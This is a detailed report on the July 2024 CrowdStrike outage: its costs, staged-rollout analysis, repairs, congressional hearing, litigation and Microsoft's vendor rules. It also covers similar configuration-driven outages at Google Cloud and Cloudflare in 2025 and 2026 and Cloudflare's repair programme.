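Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated an average loss of $44 million per affected company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. These averages are a poor guide to any one company's loss. Delta's chief executive later put its loss at $380 million in revenue and $170 million in expenses, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings. The net figure of about $500 million is more than three times the airline average and over half of Parametrix's estimate for all the airlines. Parametrix published its figures on 24 July, a day before Delta returned to normal operations.

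The $5.4 billion also covers only Fortune 500 companies, not public bodies or other businesses worldwide. Parametrix acknowledged that it had not counted losses that spread from one company to its customers.

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the total loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of the risk themselves and their policies have low limits. Fortune (2024) reported similar estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube.

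### Customers who had held their sensors back

Some of the customers whose computers crashed had deliberately kept their sensors one or two versions behind the newest.

This precaution could work only if a fault appeared soon after a new version came out. The fault in version 7.11 had no effect until July, and by then even cautious customers had generally moved to that version or a later one. Every version since February had the same fault, and CrowdStrike later had to prepare a fix for all of them. The rule that triggered the fault reached every customer "in one session", as Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security. Among Windows computers online at the time, only those with a sensor older than 7.11 were safe, and they lacked months of other improvements.

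### A staged rollout, worked through

Gradual release was already common for Windows software. For instance, when a company distributes a driver through Microsoft's update service, Microsoft releases it in stages and watches for problems. CrowdStrike concluded in its root cause analysis that it should release every detection rule in stages as well.

This illustrative calculation assumes that each of the 8.5 million computers that crashed would also have crashed in a staged rollout if it had received the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 0.1% of them first and stopped there, about 8,500 would have crashed. If the first group had been 1%, about 85,000 would have crashed.

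Those figures depend on CrowdStrike noticing the crashes before it released the file to the next group. Suppose it had planned four steps, reaching 0.1% of the computers, then 1%, then 10% and then all of them. The table shows how many would have crashed if CrowdStrike had stopped the rollout 10 or 78 minutes after it began, assuming that computers crash as soon as their group receives the file.

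| Wait between groups | Time to reach everyone | Crashes if stopped after 10 minutes | Crashes if stopped after 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 8,500 | 8.5 million |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 8,500 | 850,000 |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 8,500 | 85,000 |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 8,500 | 8,500 |

With 15-minute waits and a 78-minute response, staging would have achieved nothing. It is hard to know how quickly CrowdStrike would have responded to a staged release. Pausing a rollout takes less time than preparing a corrected file, so the company might have needed less than 78 minutes. But on 19 July it had millions of crashed computers to alert it. If only 8,500 had crashed across the world, many of them at night, enough customers might have taken longer to call.

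Long waits are safer when a company is slow to notice a fault, but they delay protection for the last group. They also cause rollouts to overlap. At about 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike would usually have had three six-hour rollouts in progress at once. If computers had then begun to crash, its engineers would first have had to work out which update was responsible. Faster detection would allow shorter waits, which would avoid most of the delay and overlap.

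Detecting a crash is harder than it sounds because the sensor stops when Windows does and cannot report the failure. If CrowdStrike had only counted error messages from the first group, it might have received hardly any and concluded that the file was safe. It would have needed to count the computers that had stopped reporting.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 computers receive a new file and each normally contacts CrowdStrike every minute. In an ordinary ten-minute period, 50 stop reporting because somebody closes a laptop or loses a connection. If 9,000 stop reporting in the ten minutes after the file arrives, a monitoring program can stop the rollout before anyone knows the cause. CrowdStrike evidently had such data, since it measured the recovery by counting online sensors. But the method works well only for faults that affect many machines. A fault that crashed one computer in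 2,000 would add only five to the usual 50, and nobody would notice.

The choice of the first group matters as well. If CrowdStrike had started with its own computers, as it did for new versions of the sensor, it might have caught the fault before any customer's machine crashed. If it had picked 0.1% of customers' machines at random, about 40 of Delta's 40,000 servers would have been included, a far more manageable number to repair. If it had picked whole companies, Delta would have been too large for a first group of 8,500 machines, since it had more than four times that many servers.

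If a thousandth as many computers had crashed, the financial loss would not necessarily have fallen from $5.4 billion to $5.4 million, because the cost of a crash depends on which computer fails and whether another can take over its work. An airline can move passengers from a broken check-in desk to a working one, but it has a much bigger problem if one of its 40 broken servers runs the program that assigns crews.

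### What staging would not have prevented

At the hearing, Mark Green said he thought a staged release would have prevented the outage. It would very probably have prevented almost all of it, provided that CrowdStrike had waited long enough between groups and watched for machines that stopped reporting. The computers in the first group would still have crashed, and they would have been just as hard to repair, with the same restart loop and 48-digit recovery keys.

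Staging also would not have fixed the fault in the sensor. CrowdStrike would have withdrawn the July rule, but any later rule that used field 21 could have caused the same crash until the company corrected the code.

The July fault was also unusually easy for a staged rollout to catch, because it crashed most kinds of Windows computer soon after the file arrived. A rule that caused a crash only when a company ran its month-end payroll could pass through every group without trouble, even with a few hours between groups, and then bring down thousands of companies on the same day. Staging can also miss a fault that affects only one kind of computer. McAfee's faulty file of 2010 disabled machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, so a first group without any of those machines would have seemed healthy.

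Finally, a company can skip the waits between stages. During a serious attack, customers may want a new rule immediately, and engineers writing in a hurry are more likely to make a mistake. Even without that pressure, counting the machines that stop reporting would not reveal a rule that failed to detect an attack, because the computers would stay online and report as usual.

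## Repairs, lawsuits and the dispute over code and data, 2024 to 2026

CrowdStrike began repairing its software on the day of the outage and changed its release process over the next month. Some repairs removed the fault in version 7.11 of the sensor. Others would have caught almost any rule that crashed computers, and with these CrowdStrike applied to content many of the checks it had previously used only for software.

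### What CrowdStrike repaired

The table is based on the root cause analysis that CrowdStrike published on 6 August 2024. Repairs marked "by 6 August" were in place by then, but the company gave no exact dates.

| Repair | Date in 2024 | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools compare the number of inputs in the definitions file with the number in the code | In use from 27 July | Nobody noticed that the sensor supplied 20 inputs and not 21 |
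| Bounds check in the Content Interpreter | Added 25 July | The sensor read past the end of its list |
| Hotfix for version 7.11 and later, with the bounds check and the missing 21st input | Due by 9 August | Installed sensors still had the fault |
| The Content Validator accepts only a wildcard in field 21 | By 6 August | A new rule could trigger the fault again |
| The Content Validator rejects a rule that uses more inputs than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August | The validator relied on the definitions file |
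| Tests with a real pattern in every field of every Template Type | By 6 August | Earlier tests used only wildcards in field 21 |
| A test of every new Template Instance | By 6 August | Nobody ran the July rule before its release |
| Staged rollout in rings, with a wait after each | By 6 August | Every customer received the rule at once |
| Customer control over when and where content arrives | By 6 August | The N-1 and N-2 policies did not delay content |

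The wildcard restriction was a stopgap for computers that had not yet installed the hotfix. It kept new rules from making their sensors try to read the missing 21st value. CrowdStrike later confirmed to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the bounds check and the hotfix were in place.

On the day it added the bounds check, CrowdStrike also made the sensor check that the length of its input list matches the number of inputs the content expects. If the two differ in future, the customer should lose a detection rule but the computer should keep running.

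The last three repairs in the table changed how CrowdStrike releases every rule. It now tests each rule internally, then sends it to successively larger groups of computers. After each release it waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and it can roll the rule back. The root cause analysis gives no group sizes or waiting times, although these largely determine how many computers a bad rule can reach.

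CrowdStrike also hired two outside security companies to review the sensor's code and commissioned an independent review of its whole process from development to release.

The published repairs do not let a computer that keeps crashing return to its last working channel file. Mike Ezell, the congressman who had described the slow repairs in rural Mississippi, asked Meyers how CrowdStrike would avoid another difficult recovery. Meyers answered that customers could now choose when to receive content. That choice can keep a computer from receiving a bad file but does not help it recover after loading one.

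### How customers control content now

In 2026 administrators could sort an organisation's computers into groups and give each group its own policy for content updates, according to CrowdStrike's reference page *content_update_policy*. Each policy had separate settings for four categories of content: sensor operations, system critical, vulnerability management and rapid response. For each category, administrators could choose early access or general availability with a delay of up to 72 hours, and they could pause any category except system critical. They could also pin a category, including system critical, to a particular version until somebody changed the setting.

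A hospital might give a few test machines early access to content updates, and delay the updates by four hours on office computers and by 24 hours in intensive care. If a bad file crashed the test machines, staff would have four hours to pause updates on the other computers. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file on 19 July 2024, so a two-hour delay would have protected the hospital's other computers, but a one-hour delay would not.

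The delay protects customers only if other computers receive the update first. If every customer chose a 24-hour delay, a fault that appeared only on customers' machines would surface a day later and hit all of them together. CrowdStrike's own computers and those of early adopters reduce this risk, provided that they resemble the other customers' machines.

Delaying updates also reduces protection, as Meyers warned the subcommittee. At 12 updates a day, a computer on a 72-hour delay runs up to 36 updates behind. CrowdStrike's sample "conservative" policy for critical systems delays sensor operations by 72 hours and system critical content by 48, but does not delay rapid response content.

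The category names can mislead. The reference page describes "rapid response" as allow and block listing, meaning lists of what to permit or stop. In 2024 CrowdStrike used "Rapid Response Content" for a wider group that included the rules about named pipes. Such rules may now belong to another category, so a customer who pauses "rapid response" has not necessarily paused the kind of rule that caused the outage.

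Troy Carter, a congressman from Louisiana, asked Meyers whether CrowdStrike could override a customer's settings to push out an urgent update, and Meyers said it could not. CrowdStrike therefore had no emergency path that could bypass a customer's delay. An emergency path is a defined way to make an urgent change with fewer checks beforehand and a review afterwards. Without one, the customer has to decide whether an attack is serious enough to end the delay.

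### The congressional hearing

On 22 July 2024, three days after the outage, the committee asked George Kurtz, the chief executive, to testify, but the company offered Meyers as the appropriate witness, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). Meyers, who testified to the subcommittee, was a senior executive who ran the company's threat intelligence business, which tracks hostile governments and criminal groups. He did not run the engineering of the sensor.

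The hearing on 24 September was friendly. Meyers apologised, and several members praised the company's openness. Mark Green asked whether updates had gone out to everyone at once and whether they still did. When Meyers said CrowdStrike had changed this, Green replied that this had been his biggest concern and gave up the rest of his time.

Laurel Lee, a congresswoman from Florida, told Meyers that CrowdStrike had blamed the validator, but that the way it released the update seemed to be another important cause. Meyers replied that the update "was not code" and that CrowdStrike had not treated such updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". He added that the company now treated them as code, which he did not believe was an industry standard.

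He restated the classification without defending it. The Record noted that nobody at the hearing asked why CrowdStrike had not previously treated the updates as code, and the company did not answer the publication's emailed questions about it.

William Timmons asked how CrowdStrike would compensate the people and businesses it had harmed, but Meyers spoke instead about getting their computers running again. In written questions after the hearing, Green cited a report by the news site Semafor in which almost two dozen former employees claimed the company put speed ahead of quality. CrowdStrike gave no number when asked how many complaints about quality control its employees had made in the past year.

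### Whether content is code

In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike described Rapid Response Content as configuration data and denied that it was "code or a kernel driver". The opposing argument is that data which controls an interpreter in the kernel acts as a program. Eric Swalwell alluded to this at the hearing when he said that CrowdStrike owed its customers rigorous checks on any update, "even if it is P-Code". P-code is a set of instructions that run through another program instead of directly on the processor.

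A detection rule consists largely of regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text. For example, "pay.*" matches "payroll", "payment" and anything else that contains "pay". An engineer who edits the expression changes the comparisons the sensor performs without changing the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike had good reasons to describe its rules as data. The processor runs the sensor, which reads the rules. Limits on what a rule can do also make it far less useful to an attacker than a driver would be. The mistake behind the outage was in compiled code, and a line-by-line review of the July rule would have found nothing wrong with it, because it used field 21 as the definitions file allowed.

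But a file read by an interpreter is not necessarily harmless data. A program in the Python programming language is also a text file that another program reads and carries out. It differs from a detection rule in how much it can make the interpreter do, and the July rule could make its interpreter crash the machine.

The company's own descriptions support this view. CrowdStrike (2024) wrote in its customer glossary that detection content "affects how the Falcon Sensor operates". According to the root cause analysis, the July content "instructed the Content Interpreter" to read the 21st entry in the list, and the interpreter picked the entry using an index specified in the channel file. The file therefore determined which location in kernel memory the sensor would read next. Five pages later in the same document, CrowdStrike states that content is not code.

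The critics' definition of code is too broad if it covers everything that can change a program's behavior, because a font and the supermarket's price list would then count as code. Calling content data led to too few checks, but calling it code would have led to too many, and putting every rule through a full sensor release would have been too slow.

The label mattered this much because CrowdStrike attached its checks to the release path, so anything classed as content skipped most of them. Nobody had to estimate how many computers a bad rule could stop, or whether those computers could download a fix, even though the answers were the same as for a faulty driver.

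By September 2024 CrowdStrike still classed content separately from code, but the distinction no longer exempted content from most of the checks applied to code. Meyers said the company now treated content as code, with internal testing, release to early adopters, then general release, and an option for customers to stay on earlier versions. He did not mention driver certification, which still applied only to the sensor. Content now gets the checks that limit how far a bad file can spread, but not those that would take too long to repeat several times a day.

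His remark about industry standards was doubtful. In August 2024 Microsoft described how it released updates to its own security product, Defender. It tested them internally, then sent them to outside customers one group, or "ring", at a time, checking each ring for false alarms and reliability problems before continuing. Customers could choose which ring their devices belonged to. This process may not cover every urgent detection rule, but CrowdStrike was not the first company to stage security updates.

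### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

The outage also exposed Microsoft to blame for software it had not written, because customers saw Windows fail. In September 2024 Microsoft invited security vendors to a summit, where they compared how they tested and released updates. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) described sharing data, tools and documented processes as the short-term goal.

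Microsoft later made this advice a condition of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make antivirus software. Under version 3.0 of the programme, members must test how they respond to incidents and follow safe deployment practices. They must release product updates gradually, using deployment rings, and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

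David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, said that rings guard against "false assumptions" about factors such as location and hardware, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. Such a rule could have helped McAfee in 2010, when its test machines no longer matched its customers' computers.

By 2026 vendors were publishing documents to show that they complied with Microsoft's programme. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* gives this as its purpose and sets out the company's practices for its home and business antivirus products. Total Defense's *Safe Deployment Practices* describes internal testing, a limited pilot, a gradual rollout that depends on measurements of how the update performs, and a broad release.

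These documents are good evidence that vendors take the requirement seriously, but weaker evidence that the content exemption has ended. Total Defense says its tests apply to "software updates", but CrowdStrike could truthfully have said much the same about its sensor before July 2024. Microsoft's phrase "security product updates" is broader and most naturally includes detection content, but a vendor that doesn't class its detection rules as product updates might read it as excluding them.

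Outsiders cannot easily check whether a vendor complies with Microsoft's requirements for safe releases. Microsoft's public membership criteria tell vendors to meet "all program requirements" and sign a non-disclosure agreement, but do not mention gradual rollout. The criteria do specify how well a product must perform in independent laboratory tests. One accepted test, for example, requires a detection score of at least 98.5%, so a vendor can show publicly that its product catches malware.

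Moving security software out of the kernel is a larger job. Meyers told Lee that, under the current design of Windows, the kernel was "the most effective way" to watch for intruders and stop them from tampering with security tools. He added that programs outside the kernel can also crash, but he agreed with Swalwell that such a crash would affect only that program.

Other vendors also wanted to keep the option of kernel access. The Record quoted an industry statement to Microsoft that it "remains imperative" for security products to have it. In its root cause analysis, CrowdStrike promised to use new features outside the kernel as Microsoft added them to Windows, but warned that significant work remained.

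Microsoft responded by developing a way for security services to run outside the kernel. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* reported on the plan, and CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that outside vendors would at first get limited access to the new platform. The same set of changes included quick machine recovery, a feature for repairing computers that cannot start. At the end of 2025 Microsoft required vendors to roll out updates gradually, but its public criteria still did not require them to leave the kernel.

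### Shareholders, passengers and other claims

Timmons told the hearing that damages were the main reason such an outage probably would not happen again. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, lists outage-related expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The total so far, about $178 million, is roughly 3% of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated the outage cost the Fortune 500. CrowdStrike also offered settlements to some customers, for an amount that it called immaterial and expected its insurers to cover in full.

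Shareholders have lost their main case against CrowdStrike. They sued in a federal court in Texas on 30 July 2024, alleging that the company and some of its officers had made false or misleading statements. The court dismissed the case on 12 January 2026. The shareholders chose not to amend their complaint and did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Other shareholders had filed derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's directors on the company's behalf. The courts had put several of these on hold until the main case ended.

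Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. The Texas court dismissed their case in June 2025, and their appeal was still pending in March 2026. CrowdStrike was also answering requests from the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission for information about the outage and, separately, about how it had reported revenue from certain customers.

In July 2026 an insurer of United Airlines told a federal court in Illinois that it owed the airline nothing for its losses from the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

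### Delta's argument about consent

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, with claims that included breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass (using or altering somebody's computer without authority). The trespass claim depends on the content exemption. Delta argued that it had not accepted automatic updates and that CrowdStrike's file reached its machines anyway. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes the airline's complaint that CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent".

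According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike answered that Delta had consented in a subscription agreement to let CrowdStrike access and update Delta's systems. It also argued that Georgia law did not allow Delta to bring such claims on top of a contract dispute.

Both accounts of the facts could be accurate, because a customer could hold back new versions of the sensor but no setting then available held back the rules. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* states that customers had "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", including its Template Types. An administrator could reasonably take that to cover everything the sensor loads, although the rules, called Template Instances, arrived separately.

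Delta's position has a weakness. CrowdStrike sent out 10 or more updates a day, which comes to over 1,400 between the release of version 7.11 and the outage. If Delta's computers took them as other customers' computers did, the airline relied for months on a service it now calls unauthorised. Delta in effect answers this by alleging that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates and broke a promise not to create an "unauthorized back door".

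A great deal of money depends on whether these claims can proceed despite the contract. ASIS International reported that CrowdStrike had brought its own suit in federal court for a ruling that it owed Delta only what their agreement provided. That agreement limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a breach, such as revenue lost to cancelled flights. In August 2024 CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put its liability at less than $10 million, while Delta said it had lost $500 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

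On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. She noted that Delta had "specifically pled" that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, according to Gizmodo. She also allowed the trespass claim to continue.

Accounts conflict on the rest of the ruling. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. According to ch-aviation, she let the case proceed except for two claims Delta had withdrawn, and found that the allegations of potential fraud deserved further review. CrowdStrike's annual report states only that the court granted the company's motion to dismiss in part and denied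 it in part.

The judge decided only that the claims could succeed if Delta proved its allegations, which is a low bar in Georgia's courts, and did not find that CrowdStrike was negligent or lacked permission. In March 2026 the two companies were still in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. The US government also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption and closed the investigation in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

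## The same gap at Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025 to 2026

CrowdStrike could not reach most of the computers that its file had crashed. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, run their programs on their own servers, where they can measure almost anything and undo a change in minutes. Both companies released new software in stages, but in 2025 Google had one worldwide outage and Cloudflare had two after sending out configuration that skipped those stages.

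### Blank fields at Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

When a customer's program sends Google Cloud a request, such as to store a file or start a server, a program called Service Control first checks that the customer may make the request and is within its quota, a limit on how much of a service it can use. Each region of Google Cloud runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from a regional database. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies every policy to all the regional databases almost at once.

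On 29 May Google added a feature for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region, according to its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces. The part of the new code that later failed did not run during the rollout, because no policy triggered it yet.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, Google added a policy that contained unintended blank fields. The database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the policy, ran the new code for the first time and tried to use data that did not exist. The code did not handle that error, so the program crashed, then crashed again when it restarted.

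Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new feature had an off switch, which the engineers had ready to use after about 25 minutes and had applied everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Service Control lacked the random, increasing delay between attempts that programs usually use to prevent this. The engineers had to hold back some of the restarts, and one large American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

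The crash also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers had also lost their own monitoring, because it ran on Google Cloud. The companies affected included OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, and the knock-on effects lasted more than seven hours.

Google blamed the missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers enable it, first for internal projects and then region by region. It concluded that with a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging". That is plausible if the feature had still been off in most regions when the blank policy arrived. But if Google had enabled it everywhere by early June, using only complete policies along the way, the code would have passed at every step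 and the first blank field would still have crashed every region.

Another promised repair would also help in that case. Google undertook to audit every system that uses globally copied data and to make such data spread in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems. The drawback is that a customer's quota may differ between regions while a change is spreading. Google was adopting advice it had published years earlier in its own books for engineers.

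Google also promised to make Service Control fail open, which means letting requests through when one of its checks stops working. Failing open is a small risk for a quota check, since a few customers might exceed their limits for an hour, but it would be a bad choice for a check on who may read a private file.

### An overlong list at Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's customers often want to keep out bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores each request on how likely it is to come from a person. A machine learning model calculates the score from measurable properties of the request, called features. One feature might be the number of pages the visitor has requested in the past minute.

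Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilt a file that listed the model's features and sent it to its whole network, according to the company's report on the outage (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200.

On 18 November a permissions change in a Cloudflare database caused it to put repeated entries in the file. Matthew Prince, the chief executive, wrote that the file "doubled in size" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That does not fit the other figures, because doubling 60 features gives only 120, and the network monitoring company ThousandEyes put the new number above 200.

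The software's response to the limit did more damage than the limit itself. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request on its way to a website, was written in Rust, a programming language in which a function that may fail returns either a value or an error. The programmers had used a command called "unwrap", which takes the value but stops the program if there is an error. The proxy therefore stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

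Cloudflare was also still running an older version of the proxy, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. A low score indicates a probable bot, so a website set to block low scores would have blocked real visitors.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare sent out a good file at 14:30, and everything was working normally by 17:06. Cloudflare's later repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), gives the period of significant failures as about two hours and ten minutes.

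According to the plan, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept staff from reaching tools they needed for the repair. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings, because the login page for their control panel used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed too.

### A switch nobody had tried, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall inspects the contents of each request for attacks but held only the first 128 kilobytes in memory. Engineers began raising this limit to one megabyte, using the company's gradual deployment system.

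During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the company's global configuration system, which sends a change to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

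The engineers used a "killswitch", which quickly disables a malfunctioning firewall rule. Cloudflare had used it successfully in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the written procedure. But the test tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules, and nobody had used the killswitch on such a rule before. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and returned an error to the visitor.

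The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The failure affected customers that used both the older proxy and a standard set of Cloudflare's firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

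Cloudflare found that the error had been in the code for many years. It pointed out that languages with strict rules about data types prevent such errors, and that the newer proxy, written in Rust, was unaffected. In November, however, the Rust version had stopped while the older one kept running. Rewriting a program in a safer language removes some hidden faults but can introduce others.

The two changes that morning served the same purpose. The engineers staged the rollout of the one they expected to affect customers, but sent the other everywhere at once because they thought it couldn't do any harm.

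### What a staged rollout of code tests

Each of these outages, like CrowdStrike's, combined a latent fault with data that the software had never handled before.

| Outage | Latent fault | Triggering data | Speed of spread | Time to reversal | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | The sensor did not check that a 21st input existed | A detection rule with a real pattern in field 21 | Sent to all customers in one session | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
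| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Service Control could not handle a blank field | A quota policy with blank fields | Seconds | 40 minutes, by turning off the new feature | Over 7 hours for some products |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | The proxy stopped if the feature list was too long | A list of more than 200 features | Sent to the whole network, with a new file every 5 minutes | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
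| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | The proxy looked for the results of a skipped rule | A killswitch on an "execute" rule | About a minute | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

A staged rollout tests new code with the data in use at the time. If Google Cloud had 40 regions, for example, and Google had released the feature to one region a day, it would have tested the code on the same existing policies 40 times. The rollout could have caught a fault in handling those policies, but it could not show how the code would handle a policy with blank fields, because no region had one.

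The age of the code is not a reliable sign of safety either. The faulty code was two weeks old at Google and nearly five months old at CrowdStrike, and the fault behind Cloudflare's December outage had been there for years. Cloudflare's engineers had also used killswitches successfully before that outage, but only on other kinds of rule.

A test with a blank field would have exposed Google's fault, and one with a list of 201 features would have exposed Cloudflare's November fault. Such tests are easy to write, and the companies should have had them. But, as with CrowdStrike's field 21, they work only if somebody thinks of the bad input in advance, which a staged rollout of the data does not require.

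Staging could have limited the damage in December. By the time Cloudflare declared an incident, the change had been on the whole network for two minutes, so even an instant reversal would have come after the damage. If Cloudflare had first sent the change to 1% of its servers and waited ten minutes, only about 0.28% of traffic would have failed, assuming traffic was spread evenly. The alerts might have taken longer to detect such a small problem, but the wait would have given them more time to do so.

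Google and Cloudflare could fix their own servers remotely, so their outages were much shorter than CrowdStrike's. But the faster repair did not limit how many customers the outages affected.

### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare announced a repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", on 19 December 2025. A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared only one before. After the December outage, Cloudflare had also stopped changing its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse changes.

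Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to a growing share of all customers, and could reverse a release automatically if something went wrong. "We have not applied that methodology to configuration changes", the company wrote in the plan. It had valued speed for much the same reason as CrowdStrike, but now conceded that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary.

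Cloudflare had aimed to finish the work by the end of March 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was complete (Cloudflare, 2026). The central part is a tool called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually. Each team decides in advance what to measure, how long to wait between steps and what counts as failure. If a step fails, the system restores the earlier version. Before Snapstone, teams could release configuration changes in stages, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many did not.

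A team can put almost any kind of configuration into a package, including a data file like November's or a switch like December's. Cloudflare described staged release as the default, but wrote that internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". When it discovers another risky kind of change, it has to bring that into Snapstone too. The content exemption is therefore much smaller, but it probably still covers changes that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous. The programme dealt with Cloudflare's own changes, whereas a customer who adds a firewall rule normally expects it to take effect within seconds.

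The second part of the programme covered how software handles a file it cannot use. Cloudflare's systems now keep the last good configuration where possible, which the company calls failing stale. If there is no earlier version, each system either fails open or blocks traffic, whichever would do less harm. For instance, if the proxy could not read a new feature file, it would keep using the old list. If it had no old list, it would let visitors through without up-to-date bot detection.

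Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, its system for running customers' programs, has a copy that handles only free customers, and new versions go there first. The company started more than 50 deployments of Workers in one week of April, often with several in progress at once, so releasing in stages had not made deployment slow. This arrangement puts more of the risk on free customers. It may also miss faults in features that large companies pay for, because free customers may not use them.

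Cloudflare built backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important services, so that a failure of its own security products would not lock them out again. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and they could reach few tools. On 7 April, more than 200 people practised using the new access in a drill.

The company also wrote mandatory programming rules, one of which bans "unwrap" in most code. AI systems review each code change and refer possible violations to a person. Cloudflare claimed that these rules would have stopped both the November and December faults before release. That is credible, since it wrote some of the rules with those faults in mind, but it is weak evidence of how well they will catch a different mistake.

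### The outage of 20 February 2026

Two months into the programme, one of its repairs caused an outage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for those prefixes. If it withdraws an announcement, other networks have no route for the traffic, and the customer's services become unreachable.

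When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare staff did it by hand. The company considered this risky, so programmers wrote a task to regularly find and remove prefixes awaiting deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explained in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task queried a database for prefixes marked "pending_delete" but did not attach a value, such as "true", to that label. The database's software treated the empty value as if the task had set no condition. It returned every prefix, and the task began to delete them all.

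It started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare began to respond at 18:13 because one of its own websites was failing, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. By then the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. Tuber and Trumic gave the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline ends at 23:03, which makes it an hour shorter.

Cloudflare had tested the process customers follow to remove a prefix, but not a task that made such changes automatically. The data in its test environment was also not realistic enough to expose the mistake.

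Stopping the task did not restore what it had deleted. Many customers could announce their prefixes again through the control panel. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, so engineers had to resend those settings to every machine on the network. As part of the programme, Cloudflare was building a system that could quickly restore an earlier snapshot of the data, but it was not yet in use.

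The task deleted about 22 prefixes a minute and would have needed over three hours to delete them all, which saved three quarters of them. This was slower than the outages of 2025, but it was not a staged rollout, because nothing checked the results of the first deletions before the task continued. Running the task on a few servers first would not have helped, since it changed a central database that served all of them. The sensible canary would have been a handful of prefixes. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker that would stop a process from withdrawing too many prefixes too quickly.

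The engineer and blogger Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, observed that work meant to make the system more reliable had contributed to the failure. He considered part of the problem unavoidable, because repairs take time and a known risk remains until they are ready. Still, it might have been safer for Cloudflare to finish the snapshot system before automating deletions, though that would have meant several more weeks or months of manual removals, which had risks of their own.

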